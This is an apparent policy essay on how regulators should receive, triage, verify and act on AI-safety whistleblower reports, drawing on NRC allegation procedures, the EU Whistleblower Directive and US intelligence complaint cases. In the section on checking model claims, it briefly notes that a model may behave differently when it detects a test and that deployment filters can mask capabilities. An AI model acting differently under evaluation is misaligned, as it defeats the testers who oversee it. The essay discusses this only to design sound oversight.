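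This is a good answer for the companies, but not for the officials who have to read the reports. The SEC can handle thousands of useless tips because it has a whole office for them, but two hundred might overwhelm a state with one AI expert. Better rewards brought more False Claims Act lawsuits without an obvious fall in quality, but this is only partly reassuring because bringing a lawsuit takes far more effort than filling in a web form. An AI scheme could limit rewards to people with a professional connection to the developer. This would exclude most opportunists, and the few thousand people left could not send very many reports.

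Rewards might also weaken people's moral motives, so that someone who would have reported out of duty begins to wonder whether the money is worth it. Beri and Baker cite a literature review that found conflicting experimental results on this question. They also cite a study of people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. These whistleblowers could expect a large payment, but they still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. People like to describe themselves this way, but nothing in the study suggests that the prospect of money had driven out their other motives.

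A less familiar objection, which seems stronger for AI safety, is that a whistleblower who receives a share of the penalty earns more when the violation is worse. An engineer who reports a skipped test the day before a release may prevent the harm and leave the Attorney General with little to punish. If she waits until the model has been on sale for three months, the violation is more serious and her reward is larger. Most people would not wait for that reason, but a safety law shouldn't pay them to. It could reduce the award for unexplained delay, or pay a fixed sum for an early report that leads the company to run the test.

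California should first protect people who report honestly, by guaranteeing compensation for lost pay and equity and by extending quick court orders to every employee. Those protections would help them even if the company never paid a fine. Legislators could add rewards later if they raise the penalties, since a share of a $1 million fine will not persuade many people who already earn $500,000 a year.

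## How should reports be sorted, checked and acted on?

When the engineer's report arrives, officials have to decide how urgent it is, how to check whether it is true, and when to tell the company they are looking into it. At first they may have little more than one person's account and the name of a folder.

Two existing procedures are useful models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, and its *Management of Allegations* (2024) gives detailed instructions for handling safety reports. Article 11 of the EU Whistleblower Directive is much shorter. It sets deadlines for the authorities that receive reports but mostly lets them decide how to check the reports.

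### The nuclear allegation programme

The NRC calls a report an "allegation", meaning any unverified claim that something is improper or inadequate in the activities it regulates. The person reporting doesn't need a minimum amount of evidence. Any NRC employee who receives an allegation should write it down and pass it to a coordinator within five calendar days, without keeping a copy. Staff refuse to hear anything "off the record" because they may have to act on it.

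A review board then takes charge. It consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if somebody may have broken the rules deliberately. The board normally meets within 30 days after the allegation arrives. It decides how much each concern matters for safety, assigns people to look into it, estimates when they will finish and records its reasons. Until the board has met, staff generally may not investigate the allegation or discuss it with the plant's operator. If a technical question is still open after six months, the board meets again, and then about every four months.

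Managers can act on an "overriding safety issue" before the board meets. Such an issue is an actual or potential threat to the public that is immediate, significant or both.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* records 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, most containing one to three concerns. Over five years, staff confirmed about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of concerns about other users of nuclear materials. A separate Office of Investigations handles suspected deliberate violations and retaliation. It opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the year to September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

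The NRC aims to resolve allegations within 180 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, but some take much longer. The agency's figures for each site, in *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* and *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*, add up to about 740 allegations from outsiders about operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026. Of these, 81 were still open at the end of that period, including at least two that had been open for 18 months or more.

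### The European deadlines

Under the Directive, an authority must acknowledge a report within seven days unless the reporter asks not to be contacted (Better Regulation, *Obligation to establish external reporting channels and to follow up on reports*, 2019). It must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, but it can do this before finishing the case by saying what it plans to do.

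*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* allows member states to let an authority close a report of a clearly minor breach, but only after assessing it and giving the reporter its reasons. Member states may also let an authority close a report that repeats an old case and adds no meaningful new information. When many reports arrive at once, an authority may deal with serious breaches first if national law allows it, but the deadline for feedback still applies to the others.

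### One report from arrival to closure

The table combines the two procedures into one that an AI authority could follow. The deadlines are illustrative and count from the day the report arrives.

| Step | Who acts | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Intake officer | Can the office reply safely? | Day 2 |
| Check scope | Lawyer | If true, is this a breach, or a danger the office can act on? | Day 3 |
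| Rate urgency | Technical officer | If true, how bad could it be, and how soon? | Day 3 |
| Check credibility | Intake and technical officers | What did the reporter see, and what could confirm it? | Day 10 |
| Preserve evidence | Lawyer, with the board's approval | What might disappear, and would asking for it expose her? | Day 14, or at once if deletion is likely |
| Review the technical claim | Technical officer or outside tester | Does the evidence support the claim? | Day 60 |
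| Decide | Board of a senior lawyer, a technical expert and the case officer | Is a breach more likely than not, after hearing the company? | Day 85 |
| Give feedback | Case officer | Does the reply answer each of her points? | Day 90 |

Suppose the engineer writes on 1 March. She says the company released its model in February without the biological-weapons test its framework requires, and she names the folder where the results should be.

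The acknowledgement should restate the whistleblower's claim in the official's own words, as the NRC's letters do. If he has misunderstood it, for example by writing that the model failed the test, she can correct him before anyone spends a month investigating the wrong claim. He should also tell her what could force the office to reveal her name. The NRC normally allows 30 days to send this letter, which is too long for someone deciding whether to go to a journalist instead. Ganz and Koch argue that the belief that nobody will act is the main deterrent to whistleblowers, and that authorities need fixed deadlines to counter it.

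The lawyer who checks scope assumes the report is true and asks whether the conduct it describes would break a rule. Skipping a promised test would breach SB 53, so this report is in scope. The NRC's investigators can likewise close a case if the alleged facts, even if true, would break no rule. A report that belongs to another authority should go there, and the reporter should be told where it went.

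### How urgent is it?

These four classes are also illustrative. An official should assume the report is true when choosing a class, because on the third day nobody knows enough to estimate how likely it is to be true.

| Class | Test | Example | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Serious harm has begun or could begin within days | A thief is copying the weights of a dangerous model | Same day, with a call to the company if that could stop it |
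| Urgent | Serious harm is possible, or evidence may soon disappear | A model is on sale without its biological-weapons test | Within 3 days |
| Standard | A breach that delay is unlikely to make worse | A developer left one assessment out of a summary it sent to the state | Within 30 days |
| Minor | A lapse with no real effect on safety | An incident report arrived a day late and was otherwise complete | Close with reasons |

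The engineer's report is urgent because customers are already using the model and nobody has checked whether it is harmless. A report sent a week before the release would also have been urgent, because officials could still have asked the company to run the test first. The NRC similarly tells its staff to evaluate an allegation before they decide on any licence it might affect.

People could exaggerate their reports to get quick attention. This would be a serious problem if an urgent rating led directly to a raid, but it should lead only to a quick review by someone competent. An official can lower the rating the next day if the claim turns out to be unsupported.

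Officials should use the credibility check to decide what to do next. They should ask the engineer whether she opened the folder herself, whether another team might keep its results elsewhere, and who would know. If she had only heard about the missing test at lunch, the report could still be true, but officials would need another source before approaching the company. When an allegation of deliberate wrongdoing is too vague, the NRC's board first tries to get more detail from the person who made it.

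### When to ask the company

The quickest way to check is often to ask the company, and the NRC does this with plant operators "whenever possible and appropriate". An operator has the staff, equipment and records to examine a problem, and it is responsible for fixing it. But unless there is an overriding safety issue, the board generally won't ask the operator if:

- the question would reveal who made the allegation, and that person has not accepted the risk;
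- the operator could use the question to undermine an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would receive the question;
- the information came from another government agency that objects.

When the board does ask the operator for a review, it also says what it expects. The reviewers must be qualified and independent, and the operator must justify how many staff it interviewed and how many documents it sampled. NRC staff should then verify part of the answer in some other way.

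The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this practice in its *Letter to NRC's Lisamarie Jarriel*, written during an earlier revision of the rules. It argued that people who go to the regulator have usually tried the operator already or have good reason to avoid it, and that managers have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own failures. It also pointed out that the NRC, unlike an operator, can make witnesses testify under oath.

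POGO's objection is strong in the engineer's case, because the managers who would receive the question may be the ones who skipped the test, and they could still run it late and backdate it. Officials should therefore first demand that the company preserve its records, then ask for the records, and then ask for an explanation.

For a weak password, asking the company is much more sensible, since no manager has much to gain from leaving it in place.

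An AI authority also lacks the cover that routine inspections give the NRC. NRC inspectors visit plants regularly, so they can look into an allegation during an ordinary inspection without mentioning that anyone complained. If an AI developer has never been inspected, it will know from a letter about one test that somebody has talked. The authority could avoid this by asking every large developer, after every major release, for the records of all the tests it promised in its framework. The request would then include the test the engineer reported without singling it out. Legislators might have to give the authority the power to request these records, but a company that ran its tests should already have them.

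Whichever way officials ask, they should try to tell the engineer first, as the NRC does before it contacts an operator. She can then decide what to say if her manager asks who complained.

The demand should cover the test results, the computer logs from the weeks before release, and staff messages about the decision. It should also cover a copy of the exact model version the company released. Developers update and withdraw models often, and by June the February version might no longer exist in usable form. Without that version, nobody could find out what a missing test would have shown.

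### Checking claims about a model

If the company sends a file of results dated January, officials should compare the date with logs showing when the company's computers ran the test. They should also check that the company tested the model it sold. Developers produce many versions before release, and good results for a December version are weak evidence about a February version that had two more months of training. Officials can check whether two versions are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each model's files. One technically trained official could probably do all this in a few days if the company hands over its logs.

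A claim about what the model can do takes much more work to check. Suppose the engineer says that the model sometimes gives useful instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. An official who types in a few questions and gets a refusal has learned very little, because models don't give the same answer every time. If the model gave a dangerous answer once in every 200 attempts, someone who tried 20 times would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers would need about 600 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer at least once, and a biologist would have to judge whether the answers were useful.

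The public version of a model may also have filters that block dangerous answers. These filters hide what the underlying model can do, which may be what the company promised to test under the framework. The testers would need the model without its filters, and perhaps the company's own testing tools. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the testers need to know the conditions under which the engineer saw the answer.

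The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no express right to test a model. The Attorney General could try to get access through a lawsuit, but the model might have been on sale for a year by then.

An authority can get technical help from three places. The first is its own experts, who can start at once and can know the whole case, including who reported it. They are the best people to check a report of a missing test. But a small office can't employ separate specialists in biology, cybersecurity and how models deceive their testers when each field brings only one report a year.

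A government safety institute should normally handle claims about dangerous model behaviour, because it is likely to have more of these specialists, along with secure computers and experience of testing unreleased models. The institute may depend on the developer's goodwill, so the authority should ask it only a technical question and decide on enforcement itself. For example, the institute can report that the model gave useful answers in 14 out of 600 attempts and leave the authority to decide whether the company broke the law.

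Contracted evaluators are useful when the institute is too busy or too close to the company. But the same few firms often work for the developers, so an evaluator may be judging a past or potential client. The authority should ask about such contracts before it sends anything. The field is also small, and an evaluator who has worked with the engineer might recognise her from the way she describes a problem, so officials should write the question themselves rather than forward her wording. If the dispute is about whether the company stopped testing too early, two evaluators working separately would be better than one. If they disagree, the authority should probably not seek a penalty, because the question is one on which competent people can differ.

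Ganz and Koch say authorities must have technical expertise or "ready access" to it. The second option is more realistic for a small office, but only if the office has signed the contracts and arranged the security clearances in advance. If it starts looking for a biologist on the day an urgent report arrives, it will miss its deadlines.

### Decision and feedback

If the company has no test results, the board should send it the provisional findings and allow two weeks for a reply before deciding. The company may say that an outside contractor ran the test and kept the records. Officials can check this with a phone call.

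If the company has no good answer, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. She could also agree to a settlement in which the company runs the test now, with an independent tester watching, and corrects what it told the public. The settlement would often be more useful, because a penalty alone would not show what the model can do. If the late test shows that the model is dangerous, the case becomes urgent. If the model passes, the company still broke its promise, but the violation is less severe.

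By the end of May the engineer should have an answer to each point she raised. The NRC's closure letters do this, and they acknowledge any facts the person who reported got right, even if those facts turned out not to be a safety problem or a violation. This is a good rule, because an insider who hears only that her report was "not substantiated" may conclude that officials think she lied. The engineer should also be able to reply, since she may notice that the company sent the results of a different test.

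Officials can't always share everything with the person who made a report. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is preparing to penalise an operator, it normally tells the operator before it tells that person. It also withholds details of security weaknesses that an adversary could use. An AI authority would need a similar rule for methods of getting round a model's safeguards.

If a case is still open, the authority should at least tell the person who reported it what remains to be done. The NRC writes to people with open allegations at least every 180 days. An AI authority could send a short message every month, since it will have fewer cases and SB 53 already requires monthly updates from companies' internal channels.

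### When reports arrive faster than officials can check them

Suppose an authority receives 15 reports a month and can check 12. After a year, 36 reports are waiting, which is three months' work. If officials take reports in the order they arrive, a new one waits three months before anybody looks at it, and by then the European deadline for feedback has passed.

Sorting reports by urgency gets the most serious ones checked sooner but doesn't shorten the queue. If two of the 15 are urgent and officials check those at once, they have time for only ten of the other 13. After a year, the queue still reaches 36 reports, all of them less urgent, and a new report of that kind waits more than three and a half months. Some of the waiting reports may be more serious than they looked on the third day, so someone should reread the queue regularly.

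Hiring enough people to check 15 reports a month would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't clear it. To clear it within a year, the office would have to check 18 a month. The NRC's investigators reduced their backlog in the year to September 2025 by closing eight more cases than they opened.

In a quiet year, California will probably receive far fewer than fifteen reports a month. But reports tend to arrive together, as they did at the FAA after the Boeing door-plug accident, and an office with one expert could fall behind within weeks of a serious AI incident. The office should agree in advance to borrow staff from another agency. It should also publish how long cases take, as Ganz and Koch recommend, because legislators who see only the number of reports may not notice when reports go unread.

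### Mistaken and false reports

An authority should expect to close most reports without finding a breach. The NRC confirms only about one in five concerns about reactors. Honest reports can go unconfirmed because the events they describe turn out to be safe, or because they contain too little information to reach a conclusion.

If the test results the engineer reported missing turn up in another folder, officials should tell her so, thank her and close the case. Her belief was reasonable, and the mistake took up only an afternoon of the company's time. Any penalty would teach her colleagues to keep quiet when they find results missing.

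The Directive requires member states to penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information. The authority should have to prove that the person knew the information was false, and it should not reveal the person's name to the company to let the company look for proof.

Someone making a false report can now use a chatbot to forge a realistic test log or chain of internal emails. This is another reason for officials to base their findings on the company's own copies, or on tests they have arranged themselves. Doing so protects honest companies from forged evidence and honest reporters from later accusations that they forged it.

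An accusation can badly harm a company even if it is innocent. A developer could lose customers within a day if news broke that officials suspected it of hiding a biological risk. The authority should keep the company's name confidential until it has made a finding, unless the public needs a warning. The Directive also gives accused people the right to be heard and to see the file, and protects their identities during the investigation.

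When the NRC's investigators clear an operator, any letter telling it so is normally public. An AI authority should be more cautious, because a public letter clearing a company also reveals that somebody accused it. The best rule would be to publish the result if the accusation is already public, and otherwise to let the company choose.

### When a danger breaks no rule

An allegation to the NRC doesn't have to describe a violation. In 2024 the agency received 20 allegations from people at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, up from four in 2023. Several were about workers being afraid to raise safety concerns. The NRC has no regulation against a work environment where people have that fear, so it can't issue a notice of violation for that alone.

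The NRC investigated anyway. According to its annual report, one team interviewed 12 people from four departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns. Another interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors, and found that senior managers had made most operators unwilling to take safety concerns to their own bosses. If the NRC had stopped after the first 12 interviews, it would have missed the problem. Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025 to check the company's response, and on the second visit they found no new problems with the safety culture.

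Allegations about the site fell from 21 in 2024, counting every outside source, to three in 2025. The managers may have improved, or some workers may have decided reporting wasn't worth it. The drop is consistent with either explanation, so the inspectors' interviews are better evidence.

The NRC can do this because plants need its licence and are used to its inspectors. An AI authority has less influence when it learns of a danger that breaks no law, but it can still give the facts to a safety institute, without the reporter's name, and ask for a test. It can also ask the company in writing what it intends to do, and set a date for the answer. If other developers' models may have the same weakness, it can warn them without saying where it learned of the problem.

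A written warning may also have a legal effect, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the Attorney General sends a developer evidence that its model creates such a risk, and a month later the developer tells the public that the risk is negligible. The developer would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know, so the statement might break the law even though the original danger broke no rule.

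This doesn't work for smaller dangers, such as a model that helps people build conventional explosives. If the authority can only ask the company to act, it should tell the reporter so before she hands over more documents or gives her name.

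## How can the channel avoid becoming a general complaints system?

A customer whose chatbot subscription renews without warning may have a fair complaint, but it isn't about AI safety obligations. If thousands of such complaints arrive alongside the engineer's report about the missing biological-weapons test, officials may take weeks to reach hers. If officials try to prevent this with strict rules about what they will read, they may turn her away because she cannot say which law her company broke.

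### Sixty real reports in 2,000

Suppose, for illustration, that a channel open to anyone receives 2,000 submissions in a year, of which 60 concern real breaches of AI safety obligations. Officials read each submission briefly and sort them well, keeping 90 per cent of the real reports and rejecting 95 per cent of the rest. They send 54 real reports on for investigation and miss six. But they also send on 97 of the other 1,940 submissions, so nearly two-thirds of the investigations will be a waste of time.

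At 15 minutes each, reading 2,000 submissions takes 500 hours, less than a third of one official's working year. Investigations take far longer. If officials spend five working days on each of the 97 irrelevant reports before closing it, they lose 485 days, more than two people's work for a year.

Officials could demand more from each submission, for example by refusing any without documents. Suppose they then rejected 99 per cent of the irrelevant submissions but also 30 per cent of the real ones. They would investigate only about 19 irrelevant reports, but would lose 18 real ones instead of six. The engineer's report could be among those lost if, out of caution, she had given the location of a file instead of copying it.

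Limiting who may file can raise the share of real reports before screening begins. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 submissions come from insiders, including 50 of the 60 real reports. One in four insider reports is then real, which is close to the share of reactor concerns that the US nuclear regulator confirms. The table shows the results of applying the original screen to three designs.

| Design | Real reports passed | Other reports passed | Real reports lost |
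|---|---|---|---|
| One entrance for everyone | 54 | 97 | 6 |
| Insiders only | 45 | 7 or 8 | 15 |
| Two entrances: insiders' | 45 | 7 or 8 | 5 |
| Two entrances: public | 9 | 89 or 90 | 1 |

Excluding outsiders spares officials about 90 wasted investigations, but it also means they miss nine real reports. That might be worthwhile if the nine concern late paperwork, but it would be a serious mistake if one comes from a customer who has found stolen model weights for sale.

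The office loses no more real reports with separate entrances for insiders and the public than it did with one entrance. Officials can start with the insiders' pile, where six in seven of the surviving reports are real, and leave the public pile, where one in eleven is real, until they have time.

### The European Commission's three entrances

The European Commission has separate AI Act channels for different groups. Insiders have an anonymous whistleblower tool, downstream providers (businesses that build on another company's model) have a complaints channel, and the general public has a complaints tool that requires a name.

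The legal basis for the public tool is Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*. Any person or organisation may complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervisory work, but it does not have to investigate each one. This suits consumers' reports, because fifty reports of the same fault may justify an inspection even if one report would not.

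The AI Office may receive a great many complaints. Since 27 July 2026 it has exclusively supervised AI systems inside large online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Hundreds of millions of Europeans use these services, and giving them the same inbox as the few thousand people who work on frontier models would be a serious mistake.

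The Commission requires more paperwork from those who have less to fear from reporting. Users of the public tool must give contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. A downstream provider must explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and email a signed form, according to the European Commission. These companies can usually handle the paperwork because they have technical staff and a contract with the model's developer. Requiring a signature from insiders would defeat the purpose of their tool. The Commission instead requires them to have a professional connection to the company, although it can't easily verify this when a report is anonymous. The rule probably works mostly by discouraging people who know they don't qualify.

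People may find it hard to tell which reporting tool to use. On its page about the public tool, the European Commission excludes complaints "about infringements of Article 53 to 55", a phrase that few people other than lawyers will understand. The Commission also describes the whistleblower tool there as open to people connected to "AI providers or deployers" (a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work), but it mentions only providers on the whistleblower tool's own page. A hospital employee who wants to report how her employer uses an AI system could reasonably conclude from one page that she is eligible and from the other that she isn't. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* includes deployers if the AI Office supervises the system directly, which is probably what the Commission means.

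An academic who tests a general-purpose model from outside may find good evidence that its developer has ignored a systemic risk, but she cannot use any of the three procedures to report it. She has no professional connection to the developer, she has not built a product on the model, and the public tool excludes the duties in question. She can write to the Commission, but the procedures do not require anyone to answer her. The simplest solution would be to let qualified researchers use the downstream providers' channel, since they, like downstream providers, can be expected to sign their names and explain their evidence.

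### Helping people to report in the right place

An eligibility statement should describe situations rather than cite articles of law. For example, it could invite a report from anyone who works with an AI developer and thinks the company has broken a safety rule or a published safety promise, or has hidden a serious danger. It should then give examples of complaints that belong elsewhere, such as a disputed bill or an offensive chatbot answer, and link each to the right office.

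The form should then ask which duty the company has breached, in words an engineer would use. The options could be "skipped a promised test", "hid an incident", "misled the public about a risk", "failed to secure a model" and "I'm not sure". The last option is essential for people who can describe what happened but don't know whether it was illegal.

"How do you know?" is the more useful screening question. The engineer can answer that she opened the folder herself. Someone repeating a rumour from social media will struggle to give an answer officials can check. The form should accept second-hand knowledge if the reporter says it is second-hand.

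Some people would rather ask questions before they file a report. According to AIWI, the AI Office's channel offers advice on the whistleblowing process. AIWI also recommends that insiders consult a free lawyer before they contact the channel. A short anonymous exchange about whether a problem belongs in the channel could save both the insider and the channel's staff from dealing with a misdirected report.

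Many reports will still arrive in the wrong place. IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that the office, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, received 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, 101 of them from members of the public, and referred 134 complaints to other bodies. An AI office should expect to refer complaints routinely and should assign staff to do so.

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an authority that receives a report it has no power to handle must send it securely to one that does, and tell the person who made it. This is better than rejecting the report, because a frightened person may not try again. But automatic referral could send the report to an office that person deliberately avoided, perhaps because a former colleague of their manager works there.

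The Commission's public tool avoids this problem by requiring the complainant's consent before any referral. An anonymous reporter may never return to give consent, so the form should ask for it at the start and let her choose whether officials may refer everything, only the facts without her identity, or nothing. If she refuses any referral but officials see an immediate danger to life, they should still pass on a warning about the danger without revealing who reported it.

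Finally, the office should publish a list of reasons for rejecting reports. It could reject a report if the facts, even if true, would involve neither a breach nor a serious danger, or if the report still gives officials nothing to check after they have asked for more detail. The list should also say what is never a reason for rejection, such as anonymity, a grudge or failure to name a law. Anyone whose report is rejected should be told why and be able to ask a different official to review the decision.

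Publishing the rules doesn't prove that officials apply them well, and this is hard to check. In the example with one entrance, officials reject 1,849 submissions, of which six are real. If an auditor rereads a random tenth of them, she will find 0.6 real reports on average, so in many years she will find none and might conclude that the screen is perfect. It would be better to reread every rejected report from an insider, because there are fewer than 150 of these and they include five of the six real reports.

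### Two broader designs

New York's Attorney General has taken a more open approach. Her September 2026 alert asked for "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity" at companies that develop AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). This was sensible at the time, because the RAISE Act had not taken effect and New York had very few AI safety obligations to list. The broad wording also means insiders don't have to find the right statute.

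Taken literally, the wording covers only activity that is both dangerous and possibly illegal. But Mondaq describes the alert as covering "unsafe or illegal conduct", so an engineer who finds a danger that breaks no law can't be sure whether the office wants it reported.

The alert covers a broad range of subjects but is addressed mainly to workers, which should keep the number of reports manageable. The risk of the channel becoming a general complaints system will grow because the Attorney General's new AI unit has a wide remit. A parent's complaint about a chatbot could be useful to that unit, since several states have sued AI companies over harmful conversations, mostly under consumer protection law. New York should send these complaints to the right lawyer instead of discouraging them, and from January it could add a question that separates possible breaches of the RAISE Act from everything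 else.

Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, proposes a broad channel through which consumers across the United States would tell attorneys general about their experiences with AI, ideally on one website shared by all 50 states. He wants positive and neutral feedback as well as complaints, because officials who hear only about failures may get a distorted picture. He accepts that respondents may still not be typical of the public. He also wants officials to check for fake submissions and keep personal information out of anything they publish.

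Inviting feedback from all AI users could help officials learn how people use AI, but it would be a poor way to find a skipped safety test. Praise from satisfied customers doesn't help investigators. Consumers' messages are useful mainly when officials combine thousands of them, whereas a single report from an engineer who knows about the skipped test could justify an investigation.

A state short of money might be tempted to combine Frazier's hotline with a channel for insiders, though he doesn't suggest this. If the hotline brought 20,000 more messages into the same inbox, the screen described earlier would pass about 1,000 of them to the investigators. Frazier's argument for a dedicated AI line is also a good reason to keep the two apart. He says specialised numbers get people to the right place faster, as when Americans who want to dig a hole call 811 instead of the emergency number 911.

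### The "urgent concern" test

US intelligence law shows how a narrow definition can stop a serious report. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the inspector general can receive complaints "from any person" about lawbreaking, mismanagement or public danger in intelligence programmes. Intelligence employees and contractors also have a much narrower route to Congress, for reporting an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint appears credible. If the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, the Director has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

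On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed a foreign leader to help his re-election campaign. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint a credible "urgent concern" and sent it to the acting Director. The Director's office asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the acting Director had to forward it. Under the law at the time, an urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority.

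The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the complaint did not qualify because the president was not a member of the intelligence community and his phone call was diplomacy. Under its reading, a possible crime outside the definition should be referred to the Justice Department, which had already happened. This interpretation of the statute was at least arguable, but it allowed an official who served under the president to withhold from Congress a complaint about the president.

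The council of inspectors general, CIGIE, protested that the opinion had "effectively overruled" Atkinson. The inspectors general also warned that employees would no longer be sure which reports the law protected and would make fewer of them (Euronews, 2019). The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied that Congress had asked the inspector general to judge whether a complaint was credible, but had not given him the final decision on whether it met the definition. It added that protection from reprisals extended beyond the definition to any employee who reasonably believed she was telling the inspector general about a violation of federal law.

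The complaint became public anyway. Atkinson told the intelligence committees that he and the acting Director disagreed, and the president released the complaint after negotiations with Congress. If Atkinson had not had the right to report that disagreement, the committees might not have known there was a complaint to ask for.

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2022) reports that Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" in 2022 to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The current definition no longer requires the activity to be under the Director's authority, but it must still be an intelligence activity. A complaint like the one in 2019 might therefore fail again, though nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the inspector general.

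A later case shows how much still depends on who holds that office. In May 2025 someone filed an urgent-concern complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It did not reach congressional leaders until 2 February 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The inspector general who first reviewed it had found one allegation not credible and had been unable to assess another. Lawmakers can still receive a complaint like this if it is urgent. But Newsday reported that the inspector general's successor, Christopher Fox, wrote that he would probably have judged the same allegations not urgent, in which case lawmakers would never have seen them.

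The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of holding the complaint back, which her office denied, according to PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026). Whoever was right, the statute made the dispute likely because it gave Gabbard, as Director, control over one step in handling a complaint about herself. When an inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee must get instructions from the Director on how to contact the committees securely, and the statute sets no deadline for giving them.

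In the six months to March 2026, IC OIG received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none to Congress. One was still open, one had been withdrawn, and two came from people who were not eligible. The office judged the other three not urgent. One of these was an employment grievance, which seems a fair reason for rejecting it.

Another rejection is harder to defend. An employee alleged that officials had abused their authority, and the inspector general decided that this was not an urgent concern, partly because the employee had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' motives and no supporting documents or witnesses. These are reasons to doubt that the abuse happened, but they say little about how serious it would be if it had. The distinction matters because, under the office's procedure, an employee can insist on sending Congress an urgent complaint that does not appear credible, but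 the process ends if the complaint is not urgent. More evidence arrived after the 14-day review, and the office may now use its other powers to look into it.

Second-hand information and possible bias are reasons to look for better evidence rather than to turn a complaint away. There is still a case for a strict test. In 2026 Gabbard's office argued, in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, that Atkinson had relied on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. Atkinson had himself noted signs of political bias in the complainant.

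A narrow definition would be especially harmful in AI safety. If California's hotline accepted only reports of catastrophic risk, officials might reject the report about the missing biological-weapons test because it shows a broken promise but no specific danger. Anyone a report accuses, and anyone who answers to that person, should have no say in whether the report qualifies.

### Lenient intake and strict investigation

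Officials can reduce both kinds of error if they separate the decision to read a report from the decision to investigate it. In the earlier example, suppose they first reject only the obvious mistakes. They keep 98 per cent of the real reports and 20 per cent of the others, which leaves 59 real and 388 irrelevant. They then ask each person who sent one of these reports one or two questions, such as what she saw and where officials could find a record of it. If the answers let them keep 95 per cent of the real reports and reject 95 per cent of the rest, they finish with 56 real reports and 19 irrelevant ones.

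They now lose four real reports instead of six and waste 19 investigations instead of 97, but they have to conduct nearly 450 short exchanges. At half an hour each, these take one official about 30 working days, whereas the 78 investigations they avoid would have taken 390.

Follow-up questions work only if people reply. If a third of the insiders never reopen the inbox, officials who reject reports for lack of a reply will lose far more real reports than they saved by being lenient at the first step. Officials should proceed without an answer when the first message already gives them something to check, such as the name of a folder.

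The test for opening an investigation should be stricter, because an investigation takes up the developer's time and may expose the reporter. Before officials approach a developer, two of them should agree that the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a breach or a serious danger, and that there is a practical way to check them. The test can be less strict when the possible harm is greater.

Lenient intake is unfair to insiders if they lose their legal protection by choosing the wrong office. This can happen in California, where the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from the public, but SB 53 does not protect a safety employee who tells that office about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

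The Whistleblower Directive allows more leeway on a report's subject. Its reasonable-belief standard also applies to whether the report falls within the Directive's scope, so someone who makes an honest mistake about which laws it covers can still be protected. The U.S. Code's intelligence provisions now treat a disclosure of classified information to the inspector general as authorised even if the person making it lacks the right clearance, provided they otherwise follow the security rules.

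AI laws should protect any confidential report to a public authority that the reporter reasonably believed could deal with it. Companies might worry that employees would send trade secrets to any official they liked. The reasonable-belief requirement addresses most of this concern, because it would rarely protect a report to an office with unrelated duties, such as a parking department. The law should also require any office that receives a report by mistake to keep it as confidential as the right office would.

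When officials reject a report because it is outside their remit, the employer might use the rejection as evidence that the employee had no good reason to report. The rejection letter should therefore state that officials have not judged whether the report is true, and the law should prevent the employer from using the rejection against the employee.
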